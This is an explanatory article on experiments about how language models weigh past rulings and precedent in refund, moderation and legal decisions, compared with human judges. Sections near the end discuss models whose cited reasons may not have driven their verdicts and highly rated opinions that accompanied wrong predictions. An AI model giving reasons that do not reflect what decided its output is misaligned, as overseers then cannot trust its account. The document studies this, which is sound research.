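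In four of the five groups, both the model and people made more accurate decisions with past cases than with rules. The gain was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points for the model and 16.0 to 23.3 points for people. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a community that discusses personal conflicts and tolerates a lot, where the gains of 10.6 points for the model and 3.3 points for people could be due to chance.

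This is a good argument for keeping a record of past rulings, but it doesn't show that precedent overrides a model's trained disposition when the two conflict. Nobody measured what the model would have decided without rules or cases, so we can't identify the cases where they conflicted. Much of the gain may come from comments on which the model had no strong disposition, since written guidelines omit much of what a community will tolerate.

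The model also only labeled past cases "relevant" or "not relevant", one at a time, and a vote over the stored decisions produced the final decision. The prompt included each past decision, so the model's inclinations could still affect the result by leading it to label a case "not relevant" because of how it was decided.

The results for people suggest that the vote mattered. After marking the precedents, each participant also made their own decision, which could depart from the precedents. In the four groups where the vote had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, only the free decisions were more accurate. Chen and Zhang couldn't test free decisions with the model because the cases didn't fit into its context.

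### One refund request and three decision lines

Yao and colleagues let the model decide after reading past cases, and they varied the recorded decisions and the facts of those cases separately.

One of the requests concerns Steam, an online games shop. The customer bought a co-operative survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. Since then, an update has removed the online co-op mode that the shop page advertised. The policy, a paraphrase of Steam's real one, promises a refund to anyone who asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for under two hours. Steam reviews all other requests, including this one, and may grant or refuse them.

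The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw three past cases that were near-copies of the request, with the same complaint about the co-op mode. In the first, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. In the second, the customer's account had a ban for cheating in the game. In the third, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. The last line of each case gave the decision.

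| What the model saw | Approvals in six tries |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 1 |
| The three past cases, recorded as DENY | 0 |
| The same cases, recorded as APPROVE | 6 |
| The same cases, with no recorded decision | 0 |

Changing three lines took the model from never approving the request to always approving it. In one approval it wrote that, "as in similar past cases", the loss of the advertised mode was a valid ground for a discretionary refund. The past cases contained no reasons, so the model had supplied that ground itself.

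A lawyer would treat the two versions of this record differently. Each of the three denials has an obvious basis that the new request lacks, such as the ban, so a lawyer could distinguish them all and decide the request on its merits. The approvals are harder to distinguish, because a shop that gave refunds to a banned player and to someone who had played for 120 hours would struggle to justify refusing a customer with neither problem. But at least two of those approvals break the written policy, and a lawyer might reject them as mistakes.

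### The full experiment

Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and the US tax authority. One author wrote 310 requests intended as close calls. To select borderline cases, the team kept only the 65 that DeepSeek approved in some but not all of four tries.

Each request had two sets of three nearly identical past cases. Under the policy, the facts supported approval in one set and denial in the other. For the Steam request, the approvable cases differed only in playing time, which was between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. The model saw each set with all decisions recorded as APPROVE, with all recorded as DENY, and with none recorded. It was instructed to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, but not to follow the past cases, which appeared as the output of a lookup tool.

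The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request, over 390 decisions in each cell. Without past cases it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decisions | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second. The outcome effect is the average of these, 41.7 points. The middle row isolates the effect of the facts. Surprisingly, the model approved the new request 26.2 points less often (before rounding) after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial.

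Yao and colleagues found the same directions in a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested the outcome effect on 34 borderline requests to six fictional shops and insurers, and added Claude Haiku 5.5 for this test.

| Effect, in percentage points | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, fictional policies | +53.7 | +31.2 | +30.9 |
| Outcomes, public policies | +41.7 | +32.7 | not tested |
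| Facts, public policies | −26.2 | −21.0 | not tested |

The exact effect sizes are uncertain because there are so few policies. For DeepSeek on the public policies, the 95% interval runs from 31 to 52 points for outcomes and from −40 to −13 for facts. But the outcome effect was positive and the facts effect was negative under all nine public policies. The outcome effect was about the same size whether the past cases came from the user's message, the model's own earlier turn or a tool.

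The 41.7 points overstate the effect of an accurate record, where outcomes match the facts and the two effects therefore work against each other. In the two cells of the table that describe this situation, the model approved 44.1% of requests after three correct approvals and 28.7% after three correct denials, a difference of 15.4 points. Both rates are below the 55.1% without past cases, so a company that added an accurate record to make its decisions more consistent could also end up approving fewer refunds.

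The two remaining labelled cells are closer to a test of binding precedent. When the shop had refused even customers with stronger claims, the model refused the new request 94% of the time, as consistency with those rulings requires. When the shop had approved even weaker claims, the model approved the new request 74% of the time. The model therefore followed overly harsh records more often than overly generous ones. But those recorded decisions contradicted the policy the model was supposed to apply, so it was reasonable for the model not to always follow them.

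### Why approvable past cases hurt a new request

Most of the effect of a past ruling's facts comes from the approvable cases. Compared with Yao and colleagues' baseline, in which the lookup tool returned no results, approvable near-copies without recorded decisions lowered approval by 22.3 points. Deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

One possible explanation is that the model infers what the new request lacks. Three past customers with the same complaint had all played for less than two hours, and this one has played for three. Reading those cases draws attention to the two-hour limit and the fact that the new request exceeds it. That can be a sensible way to use a record, since lawyers distinguish cases by looking for differences between them.

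The other explanation is a contrast bias. Strong past cases would raise the standard for approval in general. A middling request would then look worse beside them regardless of how it differs from them, much as a grey square looks darker on a white background.

The approvable cases clearly pushed the model away from the human answer on some requests that deserved approval, so their facts do not merely help it correct its mistakes. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. If approvable cases exposed real defects in a request, they should have lowered approval mostly on requests that people would deny. The facts effect was −23.3 points on the 20 requests that people would deny and −24.6 points on the 19 that they would approve. These samples are small, and the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −25 to +24 points.

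This test rules out neither explanation. A model might correctly notice that a request lacks something and then give that gap more weight than the rules justify. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need past cases that qualify for approval for reasons unrelated to what the new request lacks. Suppose Steam's policy had a separate rule for faulty gift cards, and the past customers had qualified under that rule. Comparing the co-op request with their cases would not show that it lacked anything, so only a contrast bias would make approval less likely.

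Yao and colleagues came close to this by pairing each request with the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. But for 52 of the 65 requests, every approvable copy relied on a rule under which the new request's own copies also qualified. Only four requests had past cases with no such overlap, far too few to settle the question.

Human judges are known to show contrast effects. *Relative judgments*, a study of sentencing data, found that judges treat a case more severely when the rest of their caseload is mild. Palo Alto University's *It's all relative* summarises an experiment in which people who had first read weaker parole applications rated identical applicants as more rehabilitated.

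*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence for language models too. In it, four models scored from 0 to 3 how well passages answered a search query. In every arrangement tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave passages with a true score of 2 lower scores after perfect passages than after useless ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest lists, and in the longest it scored them slightly higher after perfect passages.

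This looks more like contrast bias than the model noticing missing features, because the instructions defined each score and the passage didn't change. That makes contrast bias a somewhat more plausible explanation of the refund results. But a model might also have used the early passages to work out how strict the scale was meant to be.

If the model is making inferences about missing features, a company could help by recording which facts decided each case, so that the model wouldn't treat irrelevant differences as defects. Recording these reasons would probably help less if the model is instead applying a stricter standard in general.

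### Less similar rulings and less open questions

The experiment that used near-copies of other requests also tested how similar a past case has to be to affect a new decision. These cases fell under the same policy as the new request but usually concerned a different situation.

| Effect on DeepSeek, in percentage points | The request's own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
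| Outcomes | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts | −29.0 | −22.3 |

When the past cases were related but concerned different situations, the outcome effect fell to about a fifth of its size, and its interval reached zero. Some drop is appropriate, since a ruling on a different situation should carry less weight. But the facts of those cases were no more relevant than their outcomes, and they still lowered approval by about as much as before. A retrieved record of such cases would influence new decisions more through an unintended side effect of its facts than through the rulings it contains.

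The 9-point effect does not hold for all related cases. On the fictional policies, the outcomes of other clear cases under the same policy shifted approval by 15 to 23 points. In both experiments, though, these cases had a much smaller effect than near-copies. How much this difference matters depends on how often the search finds a near-copy. A refund desk that handles thousands of similar requests may often retrieve one, while a body that rules on a few hard cases a year rarely will.

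All of these requests were borderline for DeepSeek. Yao and colleagues also tried 72 others, mostly ones that it had always approved or always denied. Since these had no near-copies of their own, they got past cases from another request. The outcome effect was 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 on borderline requests in the same test. Grouping all the cases by what DeepSeek did in four new tries without precedents gave a similar picture:

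- on cases it always denied, −0.3 points
- on cases it always approved, 9.8 points, which could be chance
- on cases it decided both ways, 13.1 points.

So recorded approvals from a related case did not change DeepSeek's decision on a request it was sure to deny. But this test combined a firm inclination with a dissimilar precedent, and either alone might have kept the effect small. No test gave DeepSeek precedents that were near-copies of a request on which its inclination was firm.

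Luna's results partly fill that gap because many of the requests, which the researchers chose for being borderline for DeepSeek, were not borderline for Luna. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries. On those 45, the outcome effect was still 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 on the other 20.

That figure can be read as a rough override rate. If Luna always denies a request on its own, and still denies it when the past cases are denials, then the outcome effect is the share of tries in which recorded approvals overturn its decision. On that reading, near-copies with the opposite outcome overturned Luna's decision about a quarter of the time. But its decisions on some of the 45 requests were probably less consistent than they looked, because a request with a 10% chance of going the other way will still come out the same six times in a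 row 53% of the time.

A smaller test used 24 cases in which the policy gave a definite answer after one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek got 79.9% right with no past cases, 93.8% with three correctly decided ones and 81.2% when the recorded decisions were wrong. Its accuracy was no lower with wrong precedents than with none. With so few test cases, the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong precedents could be due to chance.

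### When the model thinks first

DeepSeek answered without writing out any reasoning in most of these experiments. With thinking switched on, the outcome effect on the fictional policies was 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 in a matching run without it. Reasoning about the criteria therefore made the model less easily swayed by the recorded outcomes, but their effect was still large.

Part of the reduction may have occurred because thinking also made the model stricter. Without precedents, its approval rate on the same requests fell from 54.4% to 25.0%, so many of them were presumably no longer close calls. The effects in Luna and Haiku, which both ran with their default reasoning settings, also suggest that reasoning doesn't remove the influence of recorded outcomes.

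### Re-deciding the record before using it

If three recorded decisions can reverse a model's decision in a close case, mistakes in the record will spread to new decisions. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a second model call decided each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored decision. The new answer replaced the stored one before the main model saw the case.

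They built a store of 468 past cases under the fictional policies and reversed some of the recorded decisions. In one version they picked the cases to reverse at random, and in another they reversed the ones that the search ranked highest. The table shows how far the main model's decisions on borderline requests moved toward the errors, compared with its decisions when the record was correct.

| How the model used the retrieved cases | 25% wrong at random | 25% wrong, among top search results |
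|---|---|---|
| Decisions as stored | +18.3 | +40.2 |
| As stored, with an instruction to re-derive each one | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Facts only, no decisions | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| Each case re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | +4.9 |
| Each case re-decided by Haiku | +3.9 | +9.8 |

Re-deciding the cases removed most of the damage, while telling the model to check them within the same call did little when the errors were among the top results. Hiding the decisions worked about as well as re-deciding the cases when the errors were random.

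The safeguard missed the target that Yao and colleagues had set beforehand, which was a cut of at least 70% on a measure that also counts the checking model's own errors. The estimated cut was 31 to 50%, and even that could be due to chance. Checking also had a drawback when the stored record was correct. After a check, the main model's decisions differed from those it made with the stored record in 22 to 30% of tries, compared with 15% when it simply decided again with the same record.

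A more basic problem is that re-deciding cases from their facts can undo rulings meant to override a model's inclinations. DeepSeek's own decisions had defined the correct answers for most of the stored cases, so re-deciding them with DeepSeek restored those answers. But the electricity company deliberately ruled against the model's inclination when it refused to waive the flu customer's late fee. A model that re-decides that case from its facts will probably waive the fee, and the main model will then receive the opposite of the company's ruling.

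The safeguard therefore suits clerical errors in cases that the written policy settles, but it would remove from the record the rulings that were meant to change the model's behaviour. A company could limit the damage by giving the checking model the reasons for each ruling, or by sending disagreements to a person instead of replacing the ruling automatically.

### Anchoring by earlier judgements

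The outcome effect resembles anchoring, in which people's judgements move towards a value they have just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the most extreme form of similarity, where the earlier judgement is about the same item. GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages complied with a set of rules, after being shown a wrong label that supposedly came from an earlier attempt. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages (10.2%) that it had classified correctly without the label. On a separate set of messages that an older system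 had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

A bare label on the identical item overturned only about one correct judgement in ten. Three recorded outcomes had a much larger effect on a borderline refund request, which fits the idea that most of those 167 judgements were fairly firm. The tasks and models differ too much for a closer comparison.

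A warning to disregard the earlier label reduced the changes to 4.3% without lowering overall accuracy. But when GPT-4.1 gave a numerical score, the same warning didn't reduce the anchoring, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. So a company can't rely on an instruction to remove this influence, or presumably to increase it by a predictable amount.

In ordinary use, the earlier judgements are usually about different items from the one being judged. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) gave 12 models conversations in which earlier answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no", then asked them to judge a new piece of code, forum comment or meal. The history changed the answer by about 5 percentage points on average, and five earlier answers had as much effect as 50. The average shift was 4 points on items that a model always judged the same way without a history, and 13.5 points on the items it was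 least sure about.

The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards "no", but the paper's formula, applied as written, gives an average shift towards "yes". In a closer analysis of two models' probabilities, every kind of history also made "yes" more likely. The finding that uncertain items move most doesn't depend on the direction.

Temkit's histories also combined the two influences that Yao and colleagues separated. The earlier items that received a "no" were mostly bad, so the answers could make another "no" more likely while the contrast with bad items made it less likely. That may be one reason the overall shift was so small.

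*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the effects of past verdicts and case texts separately in five small open models that judged 25 unrelated items in one prompt. The researchers stopped a model just before its verdict on one item, then replaced either its verdicts on the earlier items or the texts of the other items. On the ambiguous tasks, grading short answers and spotting harmful comments, replacing only the verdicts changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26%. On an easy task, judging how many stars a review had given, moving an item to a different batch changed only 3 to 4% of decisions.

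No one had offered those neighbouring items as precedents, so part of a past ruling's effect on a decision may be an effect that any other case in the context would have. A control like the ruling on the faulty meter would measure that part, and only the effect beyond it counts as following precedent. Yao and colleagues used past cases from other requests, which serve as a partial control. Their results suggest that most of the outcome's effect depends on how similar the past case is to the new one.

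Recorded outcomes, then, act more like evidence than like a rule. They have a strong influence when the model has no clear leaning and the past case is nearly identical, and usually a weak one otherwise. If the electricity company's model had no clear leaning on illnesses reported late, the flu ruling would often decide the bronchitis request, because the two cases are so similar. If the model firmly favoured a waiver, Luna's results suggest that it might follow the ruling about a quarter of the time. If the search found only a ruling about a customer who was abroad, that ruling would probably make little difference.

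A company could improve on those odds. The past cases in the refund experiments came without reasons, and the instructions didn't make them binding. The flu ruling includes a reason, and the company could tell its model to follow the ruling. Nobody has yet measured how much those two changes would help when a model is already firm about a decision.

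## Whether legal precedent changes the verdict or only the stated reasons

In one approval in the refund experiment, the model cited "similar past cases". We know those cases decided the outcome because the model denied the same request every time the record listed them as denials. But a model that would have approved the request anyway could have given the same reason.

Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether precedent changes judges' verdicts or only the reasons they state. Several researchers have recently tested this question on language models, in some cases by repeating experiments first run on judges.

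### Formalists and realists

Legal formalism is the view that the facts and the law, including precedent, determine how a judge decides. In its strictest version, the judge is only what Montesquieu called the mouth of the law. Legal realists reply that doctrine, the rules and tests courts have built up, is loose enough to support more than one result, so it can't fully explain the judge's choice. Political scientists who hold the "attitudinal model" go further and think judges decide by their political preferences, then write up the result in legal language.

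Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, describe intermediate positions. One is that judges pursue the policies they prefer, but only as far as professional norms and the risk of reversal allow. Another is that doctrine directs a judge's attention to some features of a dispute and away from others, without dictating the result. They also review research suggesting that lower courts sometimes write more complex reasons to hide a disagreement with the Supreme Court.

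The two main views imply different results when the precedent given to a model is reversed. The verdict should also reverse if precedent constrains the model, but only the wording of the opinion should change if precedent just supplies a justification.

Engel and colleagues point out that a model doesn't hope for promotion or worry about its reputation, but that, like a judge, it can be required to justify its decision in terms of doctrine. It's less clear that this requirement constrains a model as much as it does a judge. A judge who can't write a credible opinion for the result she wants may give that result up, because colleagues and a higher court will read the opinion. A model has nothing comparable to lose, and writing reasons can affect its verdict only if it writes them first, which makes them part of the context for the verdict.

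### One war-crimes appeal, judged by people and by GPT-4o

The best-known experiment on judges supports the realists. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics.

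The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Someone who read only the opinions would have concluded the opposite, that precedent mattered and sympathy didn't.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). They varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to the sympathetic portrayal.

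Law students had done the same in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), which compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools and found opposite results for the two groups. A larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), gave 299 judges from seven countries a similar appeal.

| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of the defendant's characteristics |
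|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | None detectable | Strong |
| 299 judges in seven countries | Barely detectable | Estimated to be larger than the effect of precedent |
| 91 US law students | Strong | None detectable |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detectable |

GPT-4o's verdict depended on which precedent was in its context, as it should if the precedent governs. But GPT-4o may have had only a weak leaning for the precedent to override. The judges' reactions to the defendant inclined them toward one verdict or the other, and GPT-4o showed no such reaction. If it also had no strong leaning on the legal issue, the appeal was a borderline case for it, much like the refund requests where three recorded outcomes could change the decision. Running the appeal without any precedent would test this.

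A judge can reasonably decline to follow a precedent as weak as the one Spamann and Klöhn describe, so GPT-4o may have been wrong to treat it as decisive. Posner and Saran take the comparison with students as a sign that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals. In a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results.

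Posner and Saran also tried, without success, to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the human judges. Its formalism therefore looks like a trained disposition that instructions in the context did not override. A company that wants its model to follow past rulings might welcome this disposition. However, GPT-4o showed it while deciding a court appeal, and a model that answers customers' requests may not follow past refund decisions as closely.

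### GPT-5 and a car accident

*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up to *Judge AI*, used newer models to repeat a different experiment, from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied to the accident, which happened in one of those two states. A fixed rule or a more flexible standard governed the choice, depending on where they sat. A rule might pick the state where the accident happened, while a standard might pick the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

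Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The strong effect of sympathy in the war-crimes appeal may therefore not be typical of judging. The weak effect of law has been the more consistent finding.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state's law in every condition, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models made errors, as the judges had. Posner presented both experiments in an April 2026 lecture and concluded that the AI "simply followed the law", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

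When a small model departs from a ruling, it may have failed to work out what the ruling required. These results make that explanation less plausible for current models, since GPT-5 evidently can apply a legal test to a set of facts without error. But nothing suggests that GPT-5 would otherwise have preferred Kansas law to Nebraska law, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the law conflicts with the model's inclination.

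A perfect score under the flexible standard is harder to interpret than one under the rule. The study counts every departure from the law as an error, although it acknowledges that a standard leaves judges some discretion. A decision-maker who never departs from the most obvious reading of a standard may not be using the discretion it was meant to give.

### Fifty thousand decisions in which precedents changed little

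The results of Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, seem to contradict Posner and Saran's. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Each experiment used vignettes, or short invented cases, about the tension between a legal rule and the justice of the particular case.

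People weighed legal rules against justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. Providing precedents had little effect on the models but a larger effect on people.

One of the three models was GPT-4o, which had followed precedent closely in the war-crimes appeal. The results most likely differed because the vignettes contained a legal rule that already settled the case, so the model would have reached the same decision without the precedent.

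Suppose a model applies the legal rule in 97 of 100 cases without any precedent, and people apply it in 60. A precedent in which a court applied the same rule can change at most three of the model's decisions, but up to 40 of the people's. Even if the model always followed the precedent, its decisions would change so little that the precedent might seem to have no effect.

The content of the precedents matters too. In an earlier study of people, Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, called a case "easy" if the legal rule gave a just result and "hard" if it didn't. They tested two combinations:

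- a precedent in which the court had departed from the rule in a hard case, followed by a new, easy case
- a precedent in which the court had followed the rule in an easy case, followed by a new, hard case.

The precedent does not require a formalist to change the decision in either combination. A court that departs from a rule because applying it would be unjust gives no reason to depart from it where the result would be fine. And if a court followed the rule in an easy case, a formalist would follow it in the hard one anyway. If the model experiments used similar precedents, we should expect a small effect even from a model that follows precedent perfectly.

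A better test would pair a precedent that departed from the written rule with a new case that is hard in the same way. Suppose the electricity company has a written rule that it waives late fees only if the customer gives notice before the due date. In one past ruling, it waived the fee for a customer who had been in a coma, because no one could have expected him to give notice. Another customer now emerges from a coma and asks for a waiver. A formalist model would refuse without seeing the ruling, but the ruling requires it to grant the waiver. The precedent then has to overcome a trained disposition to apply the written rule strictly, rather than a disposition toward leniency.

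The refund experiments fit this explanation. Recorded outcomes had a large effect on close cases, but incorrect outcomes didn't lower accuracy on cases that the policy settled. Precedent may therefore change a model's verdict mainly when the written rules don't settle the case, which is also when courts rely on it most.

Different models can reach different verdicts before they see any precedent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions on whether to recommend breaking a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A precedent against breaking such contracts would conflict with GPT-5's baseline decision in every case and agree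 with Claude's in nearly all of them, so the precedent's average effect across both models would be a poor measure of its effect on either.

Two other changes did make Katz and Zamir's models somewhat less formalist: prompting them to consider sympathy for the parties, and asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. The second change matters for interpreting Engel and colleagues' experiment, because all of its decisions were predictions.

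### Predicting the court in Strasbourg

Engel and colleagues asked seven models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 13 real cases and to write a justification for each prediction. The question in each case was whether a country had violated Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of assembly. The models read a summary of the facts that the Court's staff had prepared before the decision.

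The researchers varied what else the models received. In one condition, the models received only an outline of the Court's four-stage test, which covers whether Article 11 applies, whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. In another, they received passages from the Court's published guide to Article 11, chosen for their similarity to the case. A third condition used a graph that linked each stage of the test to its legal questions and relevant precedents. In the last, GPT-5 combined the passages and the graph material into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider, without suggesting an outcome.

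| Material supplied with the facts | Correct, all seven models | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 10 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Four-stage test | 75% | 10 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Graph | 87% | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Passages and graph, side by side | 90% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Passages and graph, merged by GPT-5 | 96% | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

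Retrieval raised overall accuracy by 7 to 23 percentage points. Engel and colleagues take this as evidence that doctrine guides the models' verdicts and not only their stated reasons. They reason that access to doctrine would otherwise have made little difference to the outcomes.

Because the task was prediction, the guide may have helped only by supplying evidence. A passage about how the Court treats bans on demonstrations is good evidence of what the Court will do next. Even a realist who thought that doctrine never influenced judges would read past decisions before predicting a new one. The guide needed only theoretical authority to improve a prediction. It didn't have to make any model accept a result that the model would have rejected as a judge.

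The four-stage test is closer to pure doctrine, since it describes how to reason and gives no examples of results. On average it made no clear difference to accuracy. So a company that only tells its model to reason in the right steps probably won't get different decisions.

#### Whether the models already had the answers

All 4,914 data points in the main analysis come from only 13 cases. An interval that accounts for this puts the 23-point gain between roughly 10 and 35 points.

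Engel and colleagues deliberately chose 13 cases that the Court decided after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, so those two models couldn't have memorised the results. The other five models might have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted all 13 results correctly from the facts alone, so retrieval couldn't improve its accuracy.

Retrieval could also have given the models the answers. The researchers used a 2025 edition of the guide, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. An edition that recent could discuss some of the test cases. If it does, the search may have given a model the Court's own account of the decision it was supposed to predict. The simplest check would be to repeat the experiment with an edition older than all 13 decisions.

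The merged outlines have a similar weakness. GPT-5 wrote them, and its training data runs to September 2024, so that data may have included the outcomes of some of the cases. Its instructions ruled out any legal assessment, but it also had to mark which questions were likely to be decisive, and that choice could reveal the outcome.

These possibilities matter most for the two models whose results seemed unaffected by memorisation. GPT-4o corrected all three of its wrong predictions when it received passages from the guide. If the guide discusses those cases, GPT-4o may only have found the answers there. If not, the corrections are a small but encouraging sign that retrieved doctrine can reverse a model's prediction.

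#### Why GPT-5 got worse

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fell from 11 correct predictions to 7 when it received passages from the guide. With low effort, it fell from 10 to 8. Four other models got every case right with the passages, so the search must have been of some use.

The formula for overall agreement with a record, a + (1 − a)o, assumes that retrieved texts never spoil a correct decision. If they spoil a share s of the decisions that were already correct, agreement is

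a(1 − s) + (1 − a)o

With high effort, GPT-5 predicted 11 cases correctly and 2 incorrectly before it saw the passages, and 7 correctly afterwards. If the passages corrected neither of the 2 wrong predictions, they made 4 of the 11 right ones wrong, or 36%. If they corrected both, they made 6 of the 11 wrong, or 55%. Either way, the passages changed many of GPT-5's predictions, mostly from right to wrong.

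It isn't clear why. General passages about a state's freedom to regulate demonstrations might have distracted GPT-5 from facts that the Court found decisive, or GPT-5 might have reached a result that was defensible on the short summary but not on the full file. GPT-5 got all 13 right when it worked from the merged outline, which suggests that it needed help identifying the relevant passages. That explanation depends on the outlines being reliable, and GPT-5 may have known some of the results when it wrote them.

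### Reasons that look good

Engel and colleagues also had language models grade the written justifications on eight criteria, such as legal accuracy, analytical depth and use of precedent. Retrieval most improved the scores for use of precedent and transparency about sources. Without retrieval, the models being graded mostly stated general principles and rarely gave the specific citations a court would.

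The paper's main quality measure, the composite score, exaggerates the improvement. It combines the quality of the answer (75%) and the retrieved context (25%). According to the paper, the composite equals the answer score for decisions made without retrieval. But the reported composites for those decisions average 0.477, exactly three quarters of their average answer score of 0.636, as if the missing context had scored zero. Passages from the guide appear to add 0.146 to the composite score, but they add only about 0.04 to the answer score. The merged outlines add about 0.14 to the answer score.

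Better-graded reasons did go with more accurate predictions overall, although only weakly. An increase of 0.1 in the composite score went with a 4.3-point higher chance of a correct prediction. When the models had passages from the guide, the relationship reversed:

| Model, with passages from the guide | Correct predictions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 of 13 | 0.633 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 of 13 | 0.641 |
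| GPT-4o | 13 of 13 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 of 13 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 7 of 13 | 0.701 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 8 of 13 | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 of 13 | 0.729 |

Only the models with the highest-rated answers made mistakes. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps weaker answers most because it makes up for weak reasoning. The graders may also have favored a thorough style, particularly since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were available as graders. Under either explanation, a reader who relied on the best-argued opinions would have relied on the models that made mistakes.

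The war-crimes experiment found a similar gap between stated reasons and decisions in people, whose opinions focused on a precedent that had no detectable effect on what they decided. Posner suggests in the lecture that models might inherit this habit because they learn law from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else moved the judge. He calls this the "official story" of law. A model could learn from it to decide by the formal reasons, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 seem to have done in his experiments, or it could learn only to cite them when it writes an opinion. Posner thinks it is unclear whether a model's stated reasons actually motivated its decision.

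The moderation experiment on reclaimed slurs gives some ground for that doubt, because the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their labels.

### Whether a cited ruling made a difference

A citation can fail in three ways. The ruling may be invented, as courts increasingly find in filings written with AI. It may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Or it may support the sentence but have had no effect on the decision.

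Automated checks mostly look for the first two failures. Engel and colleagues used a measure called faithfulness, which scores how far the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer. Faithfulness was highest when the models had passages from the guide, which was also when GPT-5's predictions were worst. The measure can't detect a ruling that the model added after settling on a result, because such a ruling may still support the opinion.

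Testing for the third failure requires changing or removing the ruling. Suppose the electricity company's model refuses 100 waiver requests, citing the flu ruling each time. The company reruns the requests without the ruling, and the model still refuses 70. The ruling made a difference in at most 30 of the refusals, even though every citation was accurate.

Removing a ruling can understate its influence when the context contains others like it. If two rulings both require notice before the due date, either might be enough to produce a refusal. Removing one at a time would then change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The company should instead remove both together or, better, replace them with rulings that require the opposite.

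Opinions can also leave out something that affected the decision. Spamann and Klöhn could detect this because they varied the defendant's characteristics, which none of the opinions mentioned. A company could test for such omissions by varying details that its rulings make irrelevant, such as how vividly a customer describes her illness, and checking whether the decision changes while the opinions still cite only the reporting rule.

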